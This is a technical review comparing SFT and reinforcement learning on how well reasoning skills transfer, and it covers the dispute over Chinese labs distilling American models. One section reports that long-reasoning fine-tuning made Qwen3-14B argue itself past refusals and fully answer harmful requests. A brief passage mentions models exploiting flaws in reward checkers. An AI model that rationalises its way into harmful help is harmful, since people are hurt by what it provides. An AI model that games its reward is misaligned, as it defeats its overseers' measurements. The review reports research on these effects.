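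Lin and colleagues also tested whether SFT fails because it moves a model too far from its starting point, as Huan and colleagues' measurements suggested. They added a penalty for changing the parameters. Under the strongest penalty, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves, up from zero, but its score on the original puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. In the card game, even the weakest penalty cut Llama's score under the training rule from 71% to 56%, and it still solved only 17% of hands when face cards counted as 5. The penalty thus preserved some instruction following, mostly by limiting what the model learned.

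### Recovery with longer training

Neither remedy addresses the damage that Huan and colleagues found outside the training subject. Ren, Wang and colleagues examined this damage in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, using the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained it on 20,480 mathematics problems, each paired with one correct long chain-of-thought solution from Qwen3-32B.

After training for one epoch (a single pass through the data), Ren and colleagues got much the same results as Huan and colleagues. The model improved greatly at mathematics but only a little at science and programming, and its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. They then trained for eight epochs, or 640 updates, and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds.

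| Updates | Mathematics (MATH500) | Competition mathematics (AIME24) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

Most scores dropped sharply within the first quarter of an epoch and later rose above their starting values. Instruction following took longest to recover and was still below its starting value at the end of the first epoch, so a researcher who stopped training then would conclude that SFT had damaged it.

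Part of the early drop seems to have occurred because the model didn't finish its answers. The average answer to a science question grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 after 20 updates, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the model at 40 updates reached an intractable equation, wrote several times that it was stuck and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. At 640 updates it made an arithmetic slip on the same problem, got a different result with a second method, then went back and corrected the error.

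The recovery also occurred when Ren and colleagues changed the teacher to DeepSeek-R1 and when they trained on programming problems instead of mathematics. Instruction following, however, got worse in some models. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, improved at mathematics, science and programming, but its IFEval score fell from 51.1% to 46.9%. The score of IBM's Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. Longer training therefore resolves Huan and colleagues' objection for Qwen3-14B, but their finding that SFT on mathematics can damage instruction following still holds for several other models.

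The dip and recovery also look like the reverse of the card game result, in which Jin and colleagues saw performance under the new rule rise and then fall. Yu and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. This is plausible because the card game's test contradicts the training rule, so a model that learns the rule more thoroughly has more to unlearn. Science questions don't contradict mathematics solutions, and habits such as checking a result are useful in both.

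### Repetition and over-training

If SFT mainly memorised, training on a few examples many times should be worse than training on many examples once. Ren and colleagues trained one model on about 2,500 solutions eight times each and another on all 20,480 solutions once, with the same batch size and number of updates.

| | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 solutions, eight passes | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
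| 20,480 solutions, one pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

Repetition gave better results on all four benchmarks and on most of the others. More varied data still helped when it was repeated enough. Eight passes through the full set did better still, scoring 66.0% on AIME24, though that run processed eight times as many examples.

Repetition does have a limit. Ren and colleagues looked for it by doubling the training to 16 epochs under increasingly aggressive settings. With the usual schedule, in which the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the extra training did no clear harm. When they doubled the learning rate and kept it constant, scores peaked and then fell. Between 320 and 1,280 updates, GPQA dropped from 58.1% to 49.7%, and programming from 51.3% to 30.9%, below the model's 37.5% before fine-tuning.

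The AIME24 score also fell, from 56.7% to 37.0%. In Chu and colleagues' account of memorisation, a model keeps improving on the trained task while it gets worse at everything else. This over-trained model also got worse at the subject it was trained on, which looks more like general deterioration than learning the training material too narrowly.

### Which examples transfer

To see which features of the data produced the gains, Ren and colleagues trained the same model on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. The first was the original set with long reasoning. The second kept the same questions and final write-ups but removed the reasoning before them. The third, from NuminaMath, paired the same questions with short human-written solutions, some with steps missing. The fourth replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints in which the player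 combines given numbers to reach a target. Its solutions, also generated by Qwen3-32B, contained long stretches of trial and error.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
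| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

(Ren and colleagues give the untrained model's GPQA score as 44.1% in this comparison and 41.8% elsewhere.)

The Countdown result is hard to explain as memorising in the usual senses. Solutions to an arithmetic game don't contain the answers to graduate science questions, yet training on them raised the GPQA score by about nine points and nearly tripled the AIME24 score. Ren and colleagues conclude that the procedures in the examples, such as backtracking and checking, transferred to the new tasks. Some of the gain may come from longer answers, because the Countdown model wrote about four times as much on science questions as the untrained one. Either way, the model learned something it could use outside the game, although its instruction-following score fell by about three points.

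Training on NuminaMath hurt programming, science and instruction following without improving mathematics. Several earlier studies of SFT used this dataset, so their poor results may partly reflect the solutions they trained on. Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the quality of the solutions rather than their length, because the model-written solutions without reasoning were also short and did much better. But those solutions came from a larger model in the student's own family, so their style may also have been closer to what the student would have written, and the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of style.

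### Small models

Smaller models gained much less from the same training. Each table cell shows the score before and after eight epochs of training on mathematics with long reasoning.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
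| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The smallest model got slightly worse even at mathematics, though it gained about 12 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It never reached the stage at which answers become shorter and more accurate. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers, until it ran out of tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model checked each candidate and gave the correct answer.

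GPQA scores overstate both the harm and the gains at this end of the range. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Scores of 9% or 14% mean a model often gave no usable answer, and some of the 4-billion-parameter model's large improvement must come from finishing its answers more often.

Ren and colleagues also compared how well the largest and smallest trained models predicted the teacher's solutions on 11 long examples. The larger model did better mainly on words that mark a change of direction, such as "alternatively", "wait" and "however". The smaller model had learned to continue a calculation reasonably well, but was poor at predicting when the teacher would reconsider. Yu and colleagues list several other studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long chains of thought.

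InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than any of these Qwen models but starts with weaker mathematics, and it gained less than a point on MATH500 from the Countdown examples, so size is not the whole explanation. Small models can also learn from examples without long chains of reasoning. After training on the solutions with the reasoning removed, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.5% on MATH500 and 40.6% on IFEval, both higher than with the reasoning included. The memorising view is therefore partly right about small models, because SFT on long reasoning can teach them the look of careful work without the skill. But the smallest model did not master the training material either, so it is more accurate to say that it failed to learn than that it learned too narrowly.

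### Against reinforcement learning

Most of Ren and colleagues' experiments involve only SFT, so they can't show whether RL would have done better. In one comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same questions, batch size and number of updates, and tried two versions of the reward for correct formatting.

| | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
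| SFT | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, format reward only with a correct answer | 86.6 | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, format reward always | 86.0 | 17.0 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 69.7 |

SFT did clearly better on reasoning, but no method was consistently better on general skills. Ren and colleagues caution that this does not show a general advantage for SFT, because they did not match total computation or the number of tokens generated, and because GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

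Ren and colleagues' result is good evidence that SFT can beat a modest RL run outside the training subject, but poor evidence about which method would win if each were at its best. The SFT model also learned from a much stronger model's solutions, while the GRPO model had to generate its own. The GRPO runs look weak, gaining at most five points on AIME24. When Huan and colleagues trained the same base model, RL beat SFT both in mathematics and outside it. Hou and colleagues matched the number of rollouts and found that the budget matters too.

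### Harmful requests

The training that improved reasoning also made the models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 300 such requests before and after SFT on the mathematics problems, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. They counted a request as successful only if GPT-4.1 gave the response the worst score, which meant that it fulfilled the request completely.

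| Qwen3-14B | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | Responses with self-justification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| After SFT, reasoning removed | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| After SFT, long reasoning | 53.7 | 67.3 |

Before SFT, the model often refused in a sentence or two. After SFT on long reasoning, it typically began with a warning, reasoned that the request could serve an educational purpose, and then gave the harmful details with caveats. The self-justification figures are approximate because they come from a program that searches for phrases typical of such reasoning. Across checkpoints, these figures rose and fell almost exactly with compliance, but that correlation alone can't establish that the justifications caused the model to comply.

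Ren and colleagues suspect that this is generalisation too. In their view, long solutions to hard problems teach a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse harmful requests. Better instruction following doesn't seem to explain the result. Training on solutions without reasoning raised the model's scores for instruction following and open-ended answer quality by more than training on long reasoning did, but it barely increased compliance with harmful requests.

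## How far can imitation take a student? The competing views

If SFT only memorises, distillation should have a low ceiling. The argument has four steps, and each has its critics:

1. Distillation is SFT on a teacher's answers. Developers who go on to train the student with RL object that this describes only the start of its training.
2. SFT memorises. Lin, Ren and their colleagues dispute this as a general rule, because some of their models followed changed instructions or carried reasoning from mathematics into science.
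3. The student therefore copies its teacher where it has examples and fails elsewhere. US security agencies implicitly disagree, since they describe distillation as the core of several Chinese companies' AI development.
4. The student therefore cannot pass its teacher. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees and gives an example of a student that did.

The conclusion would not follow even if the earlier steps were true. A student has its own pre-training, the broad training that produced its base model, so it may already be better than its teacher at some tasks the examples don't cover. Developers can also choose which of the teacher's answers to use. If a teacher solves a hard problem once in four attempts and the developer keeps only the correct solution, the student trains on better answers than the teacher usually gives.

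### Style without knowledge

In 2023, many people in the technology industry believed that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by imitating it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the text came from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, and the rest came from a research dataset and from chatbots on Discord.

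In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on these broad conversations did not improve the models on any of the general-knowledge, factual-question or programming benchmarks that Gudibande and colleagues tried.

They also tried a narrower dataset. Starting from ten real questions in Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts found in Wikipedia, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31.

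| Training data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating one skill is far more feasible than imitating a whole model. However, the scores probably exaggerate how much the models' knowledge changed. The benchmark accepts only exact matches with a reference answer, so a model trained to reply in chatty paragraphs can lose points even when its reply contains the right fact. Conversely, training on 6,000 answers of a few words each can teach a model the expected format, but those answers can't contain most of the facts in the test.

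The evidence that imitation transfers style is clearer. Before imitation training, the model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, almost the same as a second answer from ChatGPT itself (83%). In one example, a model asked to explain how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another gave a confident overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

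These findings support a low limit on what imitation can achieve. Gudibande and colleagues attributed this limit to the student's pre-training, which they regarded as the main source of its knowledge, rather than to memorisation during SFT. On their account, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, and training it to imitate a more knowledgeable teacher may teach it to guess. Benchmark scores did rise steadily with the size of the base model. The researchers described imitation models as "roughly upper-bounded" by their teachers, but noted that better-chosen prompts or RL with the teacher's help might change the result.

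### What reasoning examples changed

In 2023, student models learned from ordinary chat answers. Since DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, developers have had long chains of thought to train on, many of which end in answers a program can check.

The results on mathematics are much better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with students that began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3% on the MATH benchmark, where R1 scored 97.3%, and 72.6% on the harder AIME competition problems, where R1 scored 79.8%. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 this way. That is more than 25 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used, but still tiny compared with a pre-training dataset.

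These students had learned more than R1's style, since style alone does not raise scores on a mathematics test. But they were still weak in knowledge. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the same student scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, not far above chance. Qwen2.5 was also a much stronger starting point than the base models of 2023, so the new kind of example explains only part of the progress.

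### Imitation as a cold start

Another view is that distilled answers give a student its cold start, the initial training before RL, and that RL provides the larger gains. The student must still generate its own rollouts during RL because a teacher's answers can't replace them. Generating rollouts takes most of the compute in RL, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

A developer can also manage the cold start without a teacher by repeatedly fine-tuning its own model on answers obtained by rejection sampling, although this takes more compute. Or it can skip the cold start, as DeepSeek did. Proponents of this view say the hard parts are usually building varied tasks, stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the checker, and keeping the rewards accurate. If they are right, losing access to a teacher would slow a developer down but not stop it.

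However, the model that RL starts from can determine which problems RL can improve, as Chu and colleagues' failed RL runs on the original Llama showed. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the advantage of a better starting point compounds, because a student that can solve more problems after SFT learns from harder ones during RL, and developers can use the results in pre-training its successor.

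Teacher models can also help with RL itself. According to Anthropic, some distillation campaigns aim to generate the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that RL needs. On the cold-start view, generating these tasks is one of the hard parts. Anthropic also caught DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A student's developer can train on this reconstruction even when the teacher's developer hides the original reasoning, though the reconstruction may differ from the original.

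The cold-start view is therefore persuasive about what RL adds, but less persuasive about how little a teacher matters, because only the rollouts have to come from the student.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Lambert argues that the benefits of distillation are "very jagged". A company with no established way to train a skill can gain a lot quickly by distilling from the model that is best at it. In other cases, training on a strong teacher's answers makes the student worse, and researchers often can't predict which will happen.

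Lambert's example of a student that passed its teacher is Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of Anthropic's larger model, Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus within Anthropic. Since he was not involved in training either model, this is an informed guess, and other improvements in Anthropic's training could have contributed. The case still counts against the claim that a distilled model can never be better than its teacher, but it does not show that imitation alone was enough.

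In April 2026 the White House took a position closer to the view that imitation has a low ceiling. Its memo on foreign distillation campaigns said that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied a day later that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true. His counterexample was the cybersecurity ability of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

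How far imitation seems to take a student depends on which teacher model it is compared with. Developers collect a teacher's answers months before they release the student, and the teacher's owner may have a better model by the time of release. The student can therefore outperform the model it learned from and still be worse than the owner's current one.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which Anthropic accuses of distilling from Claude, has released a model that scores close to Anthropic's own on benchmarks. Its Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that Kimi K3's benchmark results appear at face value to put it level with the best American models, but doubts that reading. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American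 think tank, gives Kimi K3 158 points and Fable 5 163 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks.

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier by December, based on how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. If Moonshot used only Claude models older than that as teachers, Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably passed them on this measure. But Moonshot also did its own pre-training and RL, so we would learn little from this about the limits of SFT on teacher answers.

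### The dispute over Chinese developers

The practical test of these views has become how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models. This is not quite the same as asking how capable distillation can make a student, because a company could get most of its progress from distillation and still never match its teacher models.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it reported how many of the 16 million exchanges it had detected came from each of three companies. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that lasted about six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges amounted to 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies that assumption to all four companies.

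| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens (billions) | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 288–720 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

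Lambert thought the Moonshot and MiniMax totals were large enough to improve a model meaningfully. For comparison, the SFT dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. He expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect. He did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training (the fine-tuning and RL that follow pre-training).

US officials give distillation far more weight. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, as CyberScoop reported. They named the four companies in the table and two others, StepFun and Z.AI. They argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's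 *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

Anthropic itself makes a slightly weaker claim, that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses it to defend US export controls on advanced chips. In a later essay, Anthropic credited Chinese laboratories with world-class talent but still attributed their closeness to the frontier to distillation and loopholes in the controls. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, goes further, calling distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models and identifying chains of thought as the main target.

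Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more cautious in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She accepted that Chinese companies distil from American models and benefit from it, but thought this was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She said public information did not show how much it contributed. She explained that a developer can use distillation to speed up or skip parts of training, but not to steal a complete model.

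In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a report that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry, but not whether it is the main reason the gap has narrowed.

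The answer matters for proposals that American companies slow down to make time for safety work. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be after such a slowdown. They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it is relatively fixable. If imitation has a low ceiling and Chinese companies rely on it, their progress should slow when the teacher models stop improving. If they use it mainly as a cold start for RL, they could keep improving.

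### Why exchange counts do not measure capability gained

Anthropic's counts measure how many requests Claude received, not how much of its output developers trained on. Lambert notes that most distillation uses many tokens to process existing data into a small amount of good training text. In one project described by Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. After translation, these became 10,750 examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Developers also ask the teacher to grade answers or write new tasks, which may improve a student without giving it answers to imitate.

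More data does not reliably produce a better student either. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiments, 6,000 targeted examples improved performance where a broad collection more than ten times as large reduced it. Crowd workers' ratings also levelled off as imitation data increased. CNAS nevertheless treats volume as a sign of impact. It claims that even a third of the tokens in Lambert's estimate would exceed R1's SFT dataset, about 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third would be roughly 8 to 21 times as large, which is closer to one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's actual share of the estimated tokens would be smaller than R1's dataset.

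DeepSeek may have distilled a lot despite that small share, because Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects on its own models. The three US agencies allege that DeepSeek has also drawn on Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024.

Even a perfect count would not show what the developers would have done without American models. They might have paid human experts to write solutions, as American companies do, or used more compute on their own models' attempts. CNAS doubts that they could readily have hired experts, because China's industry for expert training data is relatively undeveloped. It also argues that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not invest so much in distillation if it brought no benefit. That is a good reason to think distillation is useful, but the benefit could be lower costs or faster development rather than abilities the companies could not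 have reached otherwise.

Epoch AI, in one of the few attempts to quantify the benefit, estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, so on this estimate distillation would narrow the gap without closing it. Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence is patchy. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the reason.

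To measure the effect of distillation directly, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the companies' base models nor their data, and that each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming benchmarks than on tests of abstract reasoning, which could mean that technical skills are easier to distil, but could equally mean that Chinese developers concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

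## Is the cause the training objective or the source of the training text?

Researchers offer two main explanations for cases where SFT transfers less well than RL. One is that the training objective, the SFT loss, gives too much weight to text to which the model assigns low probability. The other is that the training text usually comes from someone else, whereas RL trains on answers the model has just written. Which explanation is right matters for distillation, because a developer can change the loss with one line of code, but replacing the teacher's text with the student's own could remove what the student needs to learn from the teacher.

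Researchers have tested changes to the loss and to the training text separately. Either change can help, so neither the objective nor the source of the text is the whole cause. The evidence that the source of the text matters is strongest for forgetting, which is a different failure from not generalising.

### The weight inside the SFT gradient

Training moves a model's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the objective fastest. For RL, this direction is

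$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Policy-gradient training samples answers from the model and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. SFT follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)$, where $y^\star$ is the example answer, without sampling any answers from the model.

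Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, showed that the SFT direction can take the form of a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The equation follows from writing the expectation as a sum over all possible answers, with each term weighted by that answer's probability. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]$ is 1 for the example answer and 0 for every other answer, so all the other terms are zero. In the remaining term, the probability cancels the fraction's denominator, which leaves the left-hand side.

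SFT is therefore equivalent to a kind of RL in which only an exact copy of the example earns a reward. That reward is 1, multiplied by a weight equal to one over the model's probability of the example. The weight is 2 if the probability is 0.5, and 1,000 if it is 0.001. Wu and colleagues argue that weights this large make the updates too large and cause the model to overfit to rare examples.

The weight of 1,000 exactly offsets the example's rarity, since the model would write it only once in 1,000 attempts. The update is therefore not 1,000 times as large. If a token has probability $p$, SFT pushes up its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, with a strength of $1-p$, which never exceeds 1.

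| Probability of the example token | Weight (1/p) | Push on its logit in SFT | Push after Wu and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Ordinary SFT therefore pushes the very unlikely token about twice as hard as the likely one. This still differs greatly from RL, where an answer the model almost never writes almost never affects training.

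### Changing the loss and keeping the text

Wu and colleagues' correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. Training treats this multiplier as a constant, so it can't lower the loss by changing the multiplier. Training therefore maximises the probabilities of the example tokens instead of the logarithms of those probabilities. They apply the correction token by token because the probability of a whole answer is too small to work with. If a model gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

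They trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

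DFT beat SFT with every model, and sometimes raised accuracy where SFT lowered it. On mathematics olympiad problems, SFT reduced the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT increased it to 27.08%. Both methods used the same examples, so the loss matters.

But these benchmarks test harder mathematics after training on mathematics, so they provide little evidence about changed rules or other subjects. The training data, NuminaMath, may also have favoured DFT. Its terse solutions lowered Qwen3-14B's scores in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Because its loss gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, DFT should do well when many of those tokens are poor training targets.

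The same property should make DFT bad at teaching anything really new. The results weakly support this. DFT beat SFT by 1.4 points on the smallest LLaMA model, which could solve almost nothing before fine-tuning, and by over 13 points on the two Qwen models, which were already specialised in mathematics.

### Leaving out the hardest examples

A developer can also keep the ordinary loss and remove the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that accept images in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right, so training is concentrated on questions of medium difficulty, while SFT uses every example.

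Lu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B eight attempts at each training example. They called an example easy if all eight attempts were correct, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They used SFT on equal numbers of each kind. In one task, the model had to name the object in an ImageNet photograph. The tests used new photographs, artistic renditions of the same kinds of object (ImageNet-R), and natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A).

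| Training examples | New photographs | Artistic renditions | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Hard examples improved the model's score on new photographs as much as medium ones did, but lowered its score on artistic renditions by 14 points. In a second task, where the model had to locate a described object in a picture, hard examples lowered one of the two transfer scores by only about a point and slightly raised the other.

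When Lu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, SFT averaged 57.6 over the four transfer tests and GRPO averaged 59.5. Removing the hard examples raised SFT's average to 62.1 but lowered its score on new photographs by about two points. The hard examples made up only 13.5% of the data, but they had a disproportionate effect on training because they produced noticeably larger gradients. This links the filtering result to Wu and colleagues' account, since the examples a model never gets right are mostly ones it considers improbable.

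The filter might not work as well for distillation. A hard photograph may have a wrong or ambiguous label, and even a correct one-word label doesn't explain why it is right, whereas a teacher's solution to a hard problem can explain each step. In a smaller test on school mathematics and science, Lu and colleagues trained on worked solutions from a larger model, GLM-4.5. Keeping only medium questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 53.9 to 55.3, a much smaller gain. Training on the model's own correct answers gave 53.2, slightly worse than training on the teacher's, so text from the student is not always better.

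### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied what a model loses when it learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, programming and instruction following.

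They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and the old ones. As RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the old ones hardly changed, while SFT models matched their new-task scores only by losing older skills. Huan and colleagues' comparison was in doubt because it used unequal learning rates, and testing many settings largely resolves that doubt.

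To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough that they could train a simple network on it to completion many times. The network was given a handwritten digit and had to output any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. This task has many perfect solutions, so the researchers could compare which one each method found. They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on pictures of clothing, which it had earlier learned to classify.

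The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained networks' answers on the new task, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained at most 58%, and changes in its internal activations at most 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

They attribute RL's advantage to moving the model no further than it has to. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "2" and "8" 0.1 each, and the odd digits 0.2 in total. Sampling answers and keeping only the correct ones, which are the even digits, raises their probabilities to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 without changing their proportions. The new distribution has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original. An SFT dataset that labels every even digit "8" would be just as accurate, but its divergence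 from the original would be 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only correct samples always gives the closest fully correct distribution. They also proved that, under simplifying conditions, repeated policy-gradient updates lead to the closest correct solution the model can represent. Real neural networks do not meet those conditions, so the theorem supports the explanation but does not prove it for language models.

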